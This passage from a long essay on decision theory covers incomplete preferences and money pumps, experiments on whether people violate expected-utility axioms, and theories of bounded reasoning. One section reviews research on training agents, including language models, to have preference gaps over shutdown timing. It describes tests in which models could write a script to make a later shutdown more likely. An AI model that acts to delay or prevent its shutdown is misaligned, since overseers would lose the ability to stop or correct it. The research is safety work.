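| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Commit to accepting both | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

At least one member objects to each trade, so the committee refuses both unless it has committed to accepting them. But every member prefers the second row, because it replaces a chance of mushroom with an equal chance of pepperoni. A committee that commits to both trades acts as if it had a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. If one starting point is more likely than the other, the committee can get a similar benefit by accepting the more common trade only some of the time.

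Thornley attributes the problem to the veto rather than the gap. An agent that looks ahead can compare whole plans and choose to accept both trades because together they give it a lottery it prefers. It can do this without acquiring a general preference for anchovy over mushroom. A short-sighted agent would miss the benefit, but it wouldn't notice and so would be under no pressure to change.

Wentworth objected that an agent may plan ahead without knowing which trades it will be offered, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley answered that the agent can treat unknown offers as lotteries. Suppose that swapping mushroom for anchovy gives the agent a 50% chance of later being offered pepperoni, which it would accept. The agent is then choosing between mushroom and a lottery with equal chances of anchovy and pepperoni. This answer seems right in principle, but an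 agent in a large world would need a lot of foresight to apply it.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument is strongest when a far-sighted designer, or a process such as natural selection, shapes a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts that the designer might then give the agent complete preferences. But whether this helps depends on what the designer expects. Suppose the agent will choose once between A and B, and it is equally likely that choosing B would lead to an offer of A⁺ or that choosing A would lead to an offer of B⁺. Whichever option the designer makes the agent choose, the agent will miss an improvement half the time.

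### Is there still a gap?

Wentworth also suspected that Thornley's rule completes an agent's preferences, only more slowly, because the agent seems to gain a preference each time the rule settles a choice between unranked options. Thornley granted that the agent's preferences could become complete after it had faced a wide enough range of options, though this might take very long or never happen.

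We can test this with a choice between bowling and the picnic at ten cents extra. An agent that has turned down the original picnic must choose bowling, because the more expensive picnic is worse than what it turned down. Suppose the agent has instead turned down a slightly cheaper game of bowling, which it also couldn't rank against the more expensive picnic. It must then choose the picnic, because bowling at the normal price is worse than the cheaper game. An agent that has turned down nothing may choose either. No single ranking of the two options fits all three cases.

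So the gap does affect what the agent chooses, but we can see this only by comparing different histories. Someone who watched the agent only once, as it swapped the picnic for bowling and then refused to buy the picnic back, could reasonably conclude that it preferred bowling. The gap is still there if, as Gustafsson thinks, a preference is a disposition that covers situations the agent never faces. But a complete ranking may work just as well for predicting a single series of choices.

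Thornley has also acknowledged that, although the rule removes the pressure to fill in gaps, it gives the agent no reason to keep them. An agent that prefers x to y has a reason to resist any change that would make it prefer y, because it would then choose what it now considers worse. An agent with a gap between x and y has no such reason to resist coming to prefer x, because it doesn't now consider x worse than y.

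### Gaps and shutdown

This difficulty matters to Thornley because he wants to use gaps to build artificial agents that don't resist shutdown. An agent with complete preferences either prefers to run for longer, prefers to stop sooner, or is indifferent. Indifference isn't enough, because any small advantage of running for longer would give the agent a reason to resist shutdown. A gap can persist despite such advantages. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. Such an agent would prefer good work to bad work before any given shutdown time, but would never prefer one shutdown time to another. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, it maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.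 In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues add that the theorems suggesting that agents will try to prevent or cause shutdown all assume complete preferences.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley and colleagues, 2025) describes the first experiments, which used simple agents that moved around a grid. The 2026 work extends the method to language models. The training gives a model less reward for a trajectory length that it has already chosen often, so it learns to choose between lengths at random. One training question offers a choice between a short run, with an analysis that scores 5 or 3, and a long run, with an analysis that scores 9 or 7. The model should never choose the 3 or the 7, but should choose randomly between the 5 and the 9. This is the sweetening test for a gap, but the bonus is much larger than ten dollars added to a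 salary.

An October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that some of the earlier results for language models were partly due to the order of the options. The researchers therefore repeated the experiments with four larger models and shuffled the options. On a scale where 1 is an even split between two lengths, the trained models scored between 0.65 and 0.88, and they still nearly always chose the better work for each length. Models trained with an ordinary reward scored below 0.06 on the same scale.

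A further test measured whether the models would accept a lower score at each possible shutdown time to change when shutdown happens. In one question, a model can make a later shutdown more likely by writing a script. This lowers its score by 2 points at either shutdown time, but raises its expected score from 5.10 to 5.50, because later shutdown allows better work. An agent that ignores the probabilities of the two shutdown times would not write the script. Models given the new training chose such options 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models given ordinary training. This is encouraging because they had trained only on questions without chance, but the test used multiple-choice questions about shutdown rather than actual shutdowns.

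In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the proposal makes agents less useful. Suppose a button in the grid extends the game from two moves to five and lets the agent collect far more coins. A fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins it would gain. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness relative to the length the agent has chosen, so this loss doesn't lower the agent's score. They acknowledge that the expected number of coins would better match the ordinary meaning of "useful", but an agent that did well by that measure would have to prefer longer trajectories.

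Thorstad also questions whether an agent needs gaps in its preferences to accept shutdown. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would do harm, and an agent that cares about what people want may prefer to comply once they have asked, even if its preferences are complete. Whether future agents will care enough about people's wishes is an empirical question, so it can't be settled by the theorems about shutdown or by the money pumps.

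## What experiments show about people's preferences

To test whether real people violate the axioms, economists and psychologists ask them to make choices, usually between lotteries with cash prizes, and look for patterns that don't fit the axioms.

### Changes of mind and forced choices

These patterns are hard to interpret because people often change their answer when asked the same question again. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews experiments that present the same pair of gambles twice. When the gambles have about the same average payoff but differ in risk, subjects change their answer roughly a quarter of the time. In one study, the economist John Hey had 53 people make the same 100 choices in each of five sessions. Nobody repeated all their first-session answers in the second session, and only one person gave identical answers in the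 last three.

Random mistakes can look like violations of the axioms. Suppose someone has a clear ranking of three options but picks the wrong one from each pair 10 per cent of the time. Their three choices will form a cycle 9 per cent of the time.

Most experiments also make subjects choose, which hides any gaps in their rankings. Someone torn between bowling and a picnic might choose bowling, and later choose the picnic over bowling even though it now costs ten cents more. Since they also prefer the cheaper picnic to the more expensive one, their preferences seem cyclic, when in fact they haven't ranked bowling against either picnic. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned in 1957 that "intransitivities often occur when a subject forces choices between inherently incomparable alternatives".

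### The common-ratio pattern

In the best-documented violation of independence, people take $3,000 for sure over an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but switch to the $4,000 gamble when both chances are divided by four. Psychologists call this the common-ratio effect. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested it in 1979, 80 per cent of subjects took the sure prize in the first choice, and 65 per cent chose the chance of $4,000 in the second. A 2023 review by Pavlo Blavatskyy and colleagues found the same tendency in 78 per cent of 143 studies.

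But Graham Loomes in 2005, and Christina McGranaghan and colleagues in 2024, showed that random error can produce this result even if everyone maximises expected utility. Suppose the sure $3,000 gives someone 2 more units of expected utility than the gamble, and they misjudge each option by a random amount between −1 and 1. They will always take the sure prize. Dividing the chances by four reduces the difference to 0.5 but doesn't shrink the errors, so they now choose the $3,000 option only about 72 per cent of the time. An experimenter who compared the two percentages would conclude that they violate independence.

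McGranaghan and colleagues therefore asked people what certain sum would be as good as the first gamble, and what sum, offered at a 25 per cent chance, would be as good as the second. Independence requires the two sums to be the same. In experiments with 900 participants, they found no systematic common-ratio effect.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that the bias in the usual test depends on how the errors arise. If they arise because the person's valuation of each sum of money varies, the errors shrink along with the chances of winning, and the person should choose the $3,000 option equally often in both choices. They also show that valuations can be biased under common assumptions about errors.

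They propose a stricter test instead, which counts a violation only if the majority choice changes. Going from 100 to 72 per cent does not count, because the person chooses the $3,000 option more than half the time in both cases. By this test, 41 per cent of the 143 studies still show the common-ratio effect, and 7 per cent show the reverse.

Even a switch of majorities could come from errors if we make few enough assumptions about them. Suppose two thirds of a group prefer the $3,000 option in both choices. They always take it in the first choice, where it is certain, but pick at random in the second. If everyone else always takes the $4,000 gamble, the share choosing $3,000 falls from two thirds to one third. Echenique and Tserenjigmid answer that a test that allows for such errors would almost never find a violation of independence. They simulated 10,000 experiments on people whose preferences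 do violate it. That test detected the violation in 3 of the experiments, and a stricter test detected it in 9,727.

I think this defends the common-ratio effect well, but not the idea that it is everywhere. In the experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, the effect and its reverse each appear in 10 per cent of cases under the stricter test. The effect depends heavily on the prizes and odds. Echenique and Tserenjigmid took one set of preferences that violates independence and tried 3,645 combinations of prizes and odds. Only 383 produced the effect, and in all of these the sure prize was within 20 per cent of the gamble's average payoff. Earlier experiments had mostly used combinations of this kind.

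### Testing all the axioms together

Experiments like these assume that subjects satisfy the other axioms. In *Ever since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested all the axioms at once.

In the 2025 version of the paper, 168 students each made 50 choices about how to spend a budget on three securities. One of three equally likely states would occur, and each security paid one token in a different state and nothing in the other two. Prices changed between choices. Buying only the cheapest security gives the highest average payoff, and buying equal amounts of all three removes the risk.

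If a student buys bundle X when Y would have cost less, we can infer that they prefer X to Y. If they later buy Y when X would have cost less, they contradict themselves. Dembo and colleagues measure how serious such contradictions are using an efficiency score devised by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose Y would have cost 90 per cent of the budget when the student bought X, and X would have cost 96 per cent when they bought Y. If both budgets had been just over 4 per cent smaller, the student could not have afforded X when they bought Y, and there would be no contradiction. The score is therefore 0.96, meaning that the student wasted at most about 4 per cent of the budget. A student with no contradictions scores 1.

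Each student gets three scores, for three increasingly demanding theories:

| The choices fit | Students scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| some utility function over bundles | 63.1% |
| one that also respects stochastic dominance | 28.0% |
| expected utility theory | 16.1% |

Dominance is easy to violate here. With two equally likely states and prices of 1 and 2, someone who buys one token of the cheaper security and two of the more expensive one spends 5. Swapping the amounts would give them the same chances of the same payoffs for 4.

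For 85.1 per cent of students, the drop from a perfect score to the dominance score was larger than the further drop to the expected utility score. Theories like Quiggin's, which give up independence alone, can explain only the second drop. That drop was smaller even though expected utility theory rules out many patterns of choice. When Dembo and colleagues simulated students who always respected dominance but otherwise chose at random, only about a fifth of them scored above 0.9 for expected utility.

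Regret theory and Fishburn's theory fit the results no better. They allow cycles among three or more bundles, but they don't allow someone to prefer X to Y in one round and Y to X in another. Every student who contradicted themselves did so at least once with just two bundles. If no mistakes are allowed, this rules out any theory with stable, complete preferences for 84 per cent of the students. That is a harsh standard, since people make mistakes, so the scores are more informative. For all but four students, removing only the two-bundle contradictions requires the same cut in the budget as removing all of them, so allowing cyclic preferences explains almost nothing extra.

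Dembo and colleagues treat a two-bundle contradiction as a violation of completeness. Such a contradiction conflicts with a fixed and complete set of preferences, but it is weak evidence that the person's preferences are incomplete, because a mistake or a change of mind could produce the same choices.

These results are compatible with the earlier evidence against independence. Dembo and colleagues cite a 2022 review of 81 experiments that calls the Allais paradox "a fragile empirical finding", which is most likely to appear with small probabilities or large hypothetical prizes. In the budget experiment, every state had a one-in-three chance and the prizes were real, so the students rarely faced the choices in which people most often violate independence.

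### When the probabilities are unknown

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to 154 people who knew less about the odds. They knew that one state had a one-in-three chance, but not how the remaining two-thirds chance was divided between the other two. They could avoid the ambiguity by buying equal amounts of the two securities that paid in those two states.

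One subject did this almost every time. This person's score is only 0.66 under expected utility theory. It rises to 0.85 under a formula that, like the maxmin rule, can put extra weight on the worse of the two ambiguous states.

Not knowing the odds didn't make people less consistent overall. Their scores for fitting some utility function, and for fitting expected utility theory, were statistically indistinguishable from those of the students who knew the odds. But only 28.6 per cent of the subjects who didn't know the odds scored above 0.9 for expected utility theory, while 68.2 per cent did so for the broad class of theories that allow for attitudes to ambiguity. For 51.9 per cent, the improvement in fit from moving to this broader class was larger than the gap that remained.

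A looser theory always fits at least as well, so some of this improvement is automatic. To check how much, Dembo and colleagues compared the subjects with simulated people who chose at random but were as consistent with a single set of probabilities as the real subjects were. Allowing for ambiguity improved the real subjects' scores by more. Ellsberg's idea therefore captures a real feature of many people's choices, but not everyone's. The formula that weights the worse state fits 42.9 per cent of subjects better than any theory that respects dominance with equal probabilities for the three states, and the reverse is true of 44.8 per cent.

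### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence of cyclic preferences comes from an experiment that Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles:

| | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Subjects saw each chance of winning as a shaded part of a disc, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to ignore such small differences and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when comparing a with e. The employer used the same shortcut when comparing job applicants.

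He first screened 18 students and kept eight who seemed inclined to choose this way. These eight then chose between the options in every pair 20 times. Most of them usually chose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but e over a. Because of the screening, the experiment can show at most that some people have such preferences, not how common they are.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that Tversky's experiment may not show intransitive preferences. Tversky counted a subject as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. But suppose someone's ranking of three options changes from day to day, and is equally often A, B, C or B, C, A or C, A, B. They will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, so Tversky's method would count their preferences as intransitive even though their ranking is transitive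 on any given day. This has the same structure as Condorcet's paradox, with one person's rankings on different days in place of different voters' rankings.

A transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. So if someone's rankings change but are always transitive, the percentages of the time they choose A over B, B over C and C over A can't add up to more than 200. Regenwetter and colleagues used conditions of this kind to re-examine Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the results were consistent with changing but transitive preferences.

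However, someone who has cyclic preferences and makes a mistake a third of the time could produce the same percentages. The reanalysis undermines the apparent proof of cycles, but it doesn't show that the subjects had none.

There is better evidence for the idea behind Tversky's experiment, that people weigh things differently depending on what they are comparing. Rieskamp and colleagues describe a study of three gambles with nearly the same average payoff: a 29 per cent chance of $3 (A), a 5 per cent chance of $17.50 (B) and a 9 per cent chance of $9.70 (C). Subjects chose A over B 59 per cent of the time and B over C 72 per cent of the time, but A over C only 51 per cent of the time. If each gamble had a fixed utility, and a bigger difference in utility always made people choose the better gamble more often, they would have chosen A over C at least 72 per cent of the time.

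A likely explanation is that the odds of B and C are so similar that people focus on the prizes, which makes B look much better than C. Subjects chose A over C slightly more often than not, so the pattern is not a cycle, but it is hard to explain if people score each option separately before comparing them.

### Letting people decline to choose

Some experimenters look for gaps in people's rankings by allowing subjects not to choose. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) showed 308 people in the UK and Germany the same 15 menus of two to four lotteries five times. Subjects could avoid or put off the decision at a small expected cost.

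Subjects seldom deferred choosing between lotteries. When they did, it was mostly because the lotteries were complicated or none of them stochastically dominated the rest. Practice made their other choices more consistent but didn't make them defer less. By the last round, 57.5 per cent of subjects made choices that fitted a strict ranking, and 40 per cent made choices that fitted expected utility theory. Both shares were nearly twice as high as in the first round, although subjects had received no feedback in between.

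Experiments with lotteries over sums of money don't show that gaps are rare, because the usual examples of gaps are hard choices about careers or parents, which such lotteries are unlikely to resemble. Deferring a choice doesn't prove there is a gap either, since the person may just be tired or want more time.

Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl instead let subjects leave the choice between a risky bet and an ambiguous one to a random device. As the known chance of winning the risky bet rises, someone with a complete ranking who always prefers a better chance can be indifferent between the bets at only one point. A subject who lets the device decide at several different odds may therefore have a gap in their ranking, like Aumann's cocoa drinker. But someone with a complete ranking might also randomise to hedge between the two bets, so randomising alone doesn't show that a ranking is incomplete.

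If forced choices hide gaps in people's rankings, people should be more consistent when they can decline to choose. Dohmen and Gerasimou cite three earlier studies that found this, including a less direct test by Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti. This evidence is indirect, but it supports Luce and Raiffa's suspicion that some apparent cycles come from making people choose between options they can't rank.

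### Do violations survive reflection?

Most of these experiments test whether people's preferences satisfy the axioms, so violations alone don't show that an axiom is wrong as a norm. Even if everyone satisfied the axioms, that wouldn't show that rationality requires it, since people could all share a habit that is rational but not required.

It matters more whether people stand by a violation once they understand it, as Allais did and Savage did not. In a 2022 study, Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked subjects which axioms they wanted to follow, then let them reconsider any choices that conflicted with those axioms. Many subjects wanted to follow the axioms and changed their choices to do so.

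This suggests that many people regard their own violations as mistakes, and it counts against defending the common choices merely because they are common. But it can't settle the matter, because people may revise a choice when an axiom sounds convincing and they haven't heard Allais's reply, or when they think the experimenter expects them to. Buchak also claims only that a rational person *may* give extra weight to a guaranteed minimum. To assess that claim, we would need to know whether people who have heard the arguments on both sides, including the money pumps, still want the sure million.

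## Why weaker axioms do not describe limited reasoning

Theories that drop an axiom relax only the conditions on an agent's preferences. They still assume that the agent can work out anything that follows from what it knows, so they don't describe people who can't think everything through, such as experimental subjects who get tired, misjudge odds and change their answers.

### Four kinds of limit

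Bounded cognition means limits on the time, memory, computation and concepts with which an agent reaches its judgments. It takes at least four forms.

One limit on reasoning is computation. Suppose a courier wants the shortest route that visits 20 addresses, starting and finishing at the same one. There are about 61 quadrillion possible routes, counting a route and its reverse as one. Some methods avoid checking them all, but nobody knows a method that finds the shortest route quickly in every case as the number of addresses grows.

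Another is a lack of logical omniscience. An agent is logically omniscient if it knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it knows. Lipman (1999) points out in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* that a real person can know the axioms of set theory and the rules of inference without knowing all the theorems. Lipman thinks many computational limits are also failures of logical omniscience. The courier knows all the distances but may not know which route is shortest, even though the distances imply it.

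An agent can also be unaware of a possibility. An Irish farmer in 1840 who had never heard of potato blight couldn't have given it a probability or deduced it from anything they knew, however long they thought.

Finally, thinking takes time and effort, so an agent may have good reason not to work out something that it could. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon objected that standard theory assumes people have knowledge and computing power that no organism has. He suggested that people often decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets this standard. Someone selling a house might decide to accept the first offer of at least $300,000, without estimating the chance of a better one later.

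### Savage and the digits of π

In 1967 Savage observed that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply fully with his own theory only by computing the digit, which would be "wasteful if the cost of computation were more than the prize involved". He wondered whether anyone could improve the theory in this respect, or whether the attempt would lead to paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but am unable to demonstrate".

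The problem comes from the laws of probability. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is true in every logically possible situation, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A statement can't be less probable than one that implies it, so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is a 7.

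I. J. Good had already recognised this difficulty in 1950. Several writers proposed that an implication should constrain a person's probabilities only once they have discovered it. One was the philosopher Ian Hacking, whose 1967 essay *Slightly more realistic personal probability* quotes Savage's remark. The proposal fits the Dutch book arguments for the laws of probability. Someone who pays 50 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 only if some remote digit is even may be certain to lose, but a bookmaker who can't compute the digit either can't tell who is certain to lose. Garrabrant and colleagues object that Hacking's approach doesn't settle which probabilities the person should have before they discover the implication.

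### The same bet under weaker axioms

We can test the weaker theories with a bet from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023). You can have $60 for certain, or a ticket that pays $100 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Nobody has computed this digit, and probably nobody ever will. If nobody can predict such digits better than by tossing a coin, it seems rational to take the $60.

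Standard theory doesn't recommend this. If states are logically possible ways the world might be, the digit is the same in all of them. So the ticket is either a sure $100 or a sure $0, and the theory recommends taking it if the digit is a 1 and taking the $60 otherwise.

Dropping an axiom doesn't change this advice:

- Bewley's theory uses a set of probability distributions. But each distribution in the set divides a total probability of 1 among the possible states, so they all give the true digit a probability of 1. They can't disagree about the ticket, and there is no gap.
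- Buchak's theory lets a person give less weight to gains they might not get. But here the probability of winning is 1 or 0, and the risk function leaves these two values unchanged.
- Regret theory compares the two options in each possible state. If the digit is a 1, there is no state in which the person regrets choosing the ticket.

The table compares these theories with expected utility theory, assuming that utility is proportional to money. The regret theory scores compare the ticket with the $60, so a positive score favours the ticket. The last column adds a second state, so the agent treats both digits as possible. Each digit has a probability of ½, except in Bewley's theory, where the probability of a 1 ranges from 0.3 to 0.7.

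| | The digit is 1 in every state | The digit is 0 in every state | Both digits are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Bewley's set of probabilities | 100 on all | 0 on all | 30 to 70 |
| Risk-weighted utility, r(p) = p² | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Regret theory, differences cubed | +64,000 | −216,000 | −76,000 |

The theories differ in an interesting way only in the last column, where Bewley's theory leaves the ticket and the $60 unranked and the others favour the $60. But one of the two states in that column is logically impossible, so we have changed what counts as a state. Once we do that, ordinary expected utility theory also gives the sensible answer, and we don't need to drop any axioms.

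The same is true of fairness. Suppose a planner without a coin decides to give the kidney to Ann if the 87,653rd digit of π is odd and to Bob if it is even, and then looks the digit up. If nobody involved knew the digit beforehand, this seems as fair as tossing a coin. But if only logically possible states count, one patient had no chance. Epstein and Segal's formula then gives the procedure no more value than handing the kidney to the winner.

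Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a case in which logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. In a version with dollars, a program that doesn't randomise can take either $50 or a mystery prize. The prize is $100 if the program takes the $50 when it faces this choice, and nothing otherwise. If the program knew that it would take the $50, the prize would be worth $100, so it would choose the prize instead. If it knew that it would choose the prize, the prize would be worth nothing, so it would take the $50. No program can know what it will do here and also choose the option that is better given that knowledge. Weaker axioms don't help, because each comparison is between two sure sums of money, and the larger sum is better under all these theories.

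### Expected utility over impossible states

Lipman shows that an agent without logical omniscience can still maximise expected utility. In his example, a person can choose between $100 and a box. They know that the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is a 1, and contains $200 otherwise. If the digit isn't a 1, the box contains $200 in every logically possible state, but someone who hasn't computed the digit may reasonably prefer the $100. To represent this person's doubt, we need a state in which the digit is a 1, which philosophers call an impossible possible world. If the person gives this state a probability of 1/10 and getting nothing has utility 0, they prefer the $100 when its utility is more than nine tenths that of $200.

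Lipman sees several problems with adding every impossible state to Savage's theory from the start. If the person can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, we need at least 100,000 states, and the theory requires the person to have preferences between all possible ways of assigning payoffs to those states. This is a strange way to model someone with limited powers of reasoning. The theory also requires sensible preferences after any piece of news, including the news that envelope A contains $10 more than B, B $10 more than C, and C $10 more than A.

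Lipman therefore derives the impossible states from the person's preferences:

1. Start with the person's preferences between ordinary options after they receive each consistent set of information.
2. Look for logically equivalent information that leads to different preferences. The person hasn't recognised the equivalence, so add an impossible state in which one set of information is true and the other is not.
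3. Assign utilities, probabilities and payoffs in the impossible states so that expected utility reproduces all the preferences.

He proves that this is possible under fairly weak conditions. A utility function must represent the person's preferences after each set of information, so these preferences must be complete and transitive. The person's reactions must also imply a consistent ordering of information by how much they learn from it. The remaining condition is technical.

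Lipman's consistency condition excludes some of the people we might most want to describe, such as someone with time for only one step of reasoning. Suppose they can deduce a second fact from a first, and could deduce a third if told the second, but can't get from the first to the third. Then they learn at least as much from the first fact as from the second, and at least as much from the second as from the third, but not as much from the first as from the third. The condition rules out this combination.

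Even a person who recognises every logical equivalence may have preferences that violate the sure-thing principle over the possible states. Lipman shows that adding impossible states can make these preferences fit expected utility theory anyway. So we can sometimes describe a person who reasons poorly as maximising expected utility, but this description doesn't imply that their preferences satisfy Savage's axioms over the original states.

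A simpler example shows that satisfying the axioms requires no reasoning ability. A program that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies all four axioms, because a utility function that assigns the same number to every outcome represents its preferences.

Unlimited reasoning doesn't guarantee that an agent satisfies the axioms. Someone who knew every digit of π could still be torn between saving their mother and saving their father, or give a guaranteed million more weight than expected utility theory allows. They also couldn't calculate how many black balls are in Ellsberg's urn, because nothing they know implies the answer.

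### Is it easier to find the best option?

Weaker axioms don't in general make choosing less work, because each of these theories includes expected utility theory as a special case. A method that could quickly find the best option for every agent covered by one of these theories could also do so for every agent that maximises expected utility. For example, a courier who cares only about distance has to find the shortest route whichever theory we use.

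The weaker theories often require more work. With 100 options and ten utility functions, an agent has to calculate 1,000 expected utilities instead of 100. With transitive preferences, an agent can find the best of 100 options in 99 comparisons by keeping the better option each time. If preferences can form cycles, the agent may have to look at all 4,950 pairs.

Gaps in a ranking can make it easier to find a *permissible* option. For example, an agent that doesn't rank any of its options may pick any of them. But if the agent has a set of utility functions, the obvious shortcut is to maximise the expected value of one of them, which is an ordinary expected utility problem.

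Someone who removes the clearly bad options still has to choose among the rest. Manski imagines a farmer with three fields and two possible uses for each, which gives eight plans. Comparing profits in two possible states rules out two plans and leaves six. The farmer then needs a criterion for choosing among the six, such as the highest worst-case profit, and Manski deliberately does not recommend one.

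Manski complains that axiomatic theory starts from an agent with a ready-made ranking. His complaint still applies if we drop completeness, because the ranking can then have gaps but we have no account of how the agent reached it.

### Deciding how long to think

Theories designed for limited reasoners change other parts of the standard account. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) traces the idea of taking computation into account back to Good and Simon. Good proposed maximising expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by thinking.

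Suppose you could compute the digit in the $60 bet after all, and you think it is equally likely to be a 0 or a 1. If you compute it first, you have an equal chance of getting $100 or $60, which averages $80. If you don't, you will take the $60. So the computation is worth doing if it costs less than $20. This calculation assigns a probability of ½ to a mathematical fact, so we can't state the problem in a theory that assumes logical omniscience.

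It also leads to a regress, because working out how long to think can be harder than the original problem, and we then have to decide how long to spend on that. Lipman reports the common objection that such theories assume people can solve a harder problem than the one they supposedly couldn't solve. His own theory avoids the regress because it only represents the person's preferences and doesn't require the person to calculate anything. Simon's house seller avoids it by using a fixed rule for when to stop.

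Another approach is to limit an agent's computation instead of deducting utility for it. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* describes models in which the agent is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. Suppose such a machine rates a restaurant on a scale from 1 to 5. It starts at 3, moves up one after each good meal and down one after each bad meal, and stays where it is if it can't move further. Four good meals followed by two bad ones leave it at 3. The same meals with the bad ones first leave it at 5. The order affects the rating because the machine can't record further good meals once it reaches 5. This is a limit on memory, and the machine could still maximise expected utility given whatever probabilities it attaches to its five states.

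Some behaviour that looks biased may therefore be a sensible use of limited resources. Cognitive scientists look for such explanations through resource-rational analysis, which compares the strategies a person could use and predicts that people will use the one that best balances accuracy and effort. Suppose choosing the better of two restaurants is worth $10 to you, and reading a review takes 50 cents' worth of your time. If the first review raises your chance of choosing correctly from 50 to 70 per cent, it is worth $2. If a second raises it only to 74 per cent, it is worth 40 cents, so it makes sense to stop after one.

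The researcher does this calculation, so the person doesn't have to. But, as with redescribing outcomes, a researcher who is free to assume how much effort reasoning takes can make almost any mistake look efficient. The explanation is convincing only if there is separate evidence about that effort, such as how long people take to answer.

### Choosing a program instead of an act

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian stop the regress by asking which program an agent should run instead of which act it should choose. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they call a program bounded optimal if no other program the same machine can run would do better in the environments it faces. Such a program doesn't have to calculate how long to deliberate, because its designer has already accounted for the machine's speed and the available time.

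Which program is best depends on the range of environments we judge it in. If we judge programs only by the $60 bet, and the digit happens to be a 1, the best program takes the ticket without calculating anything, since it gets $100 by luck. If we judge them by their average result over many remote digits, always refusing the ticket is better than always taking it, because refusing earns $60 and taking it earns about $50.

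Oesterheld and colleagues note that such programs are generally hard to design, because the designer has to search a huge number of them and is a limited reasoner too. Russell and Subramanian also propose a more lenient standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor, it matches the best program on the original machine whenever the problems are hard enough.

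### Prices for unproved theorems

None of this explains which probabilities to give to mathematical claims that nobody has proved or refuted. We can't require full consistency because, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), no computable assignment of probabilities can be consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. So a computer that gives a probability to every statement of arithmetic has to break the laws of probability somewhere.

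Garrabrant and colleagues therefore weaken the requirement that nobody can exploit a person's beliefs. They treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of ½. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one. Roughly speaking, a logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices don't allow unlimited profits at limited risk to any trader whose strategy is quick enough to compute.

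Suppose the price of "the nth decimal digit of π is a 7" stayed at 20 cents as n grew. A trader could sell a share in each of these statements and pay out $1 on about one in ten, making an average of 10 cents per share. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, unless traders have a quick way to predict the digits and use it to move the prices towards the truth. Someone who could compute every digit instantly could still make a fortune, but the requirement doesn't cover such traders.

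Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this requirement and prove that its probabilities become fully consistent in the limit. They acknowledge that it is impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently, has only poor guarantees of how soon its probabilities become good, and doesn't make decisions.

Oesterheld and colleagues use a similar idea for decisions. Their agent faces a long series of choices and considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The hypotheses bid for control in an auction, and none can bid more money than it has. The winner determines the choice, pays the amount it promised and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money, but small regular allowances let it try again later.

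In one of their examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between a remote binary digit of π, which pays 0 or 1, and a sure payment that varies. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Others recommend the digit and promise slightly less than ½, and these promises are met on average if the digits average ½. The agent can't keep expecting less than these reliable hypotheses promise, and it can't keep expecting more than it gets. If it can't predict the digits, it can meet both conditions only by taking the digit when the sure payment is below ½ and the sure payment when it is above ½, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

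Someone who maximised expected utility and treated the digits as coin tosses would do the same, so here a theory built for limited reasoners leads back to expected utility. But the guarantee applies only in the long run. The agent may make any choices at all in its first million rounds, and someone who gets the $60 offer only once can't learn from the theory whether to accept it. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify the best use of, say, ten hours on a particular computer for every problem we might face.

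## Where limited reasoning and the axioms do meet

Limited reasoning is different from violating the axioms, but it can lead to violations. Someone who hasn't finished comparing two options doesn't yet have a preference between them. Someone who faces too many decisions to consider together may make choices that no utility function fits.

### Gaps that more thought would close

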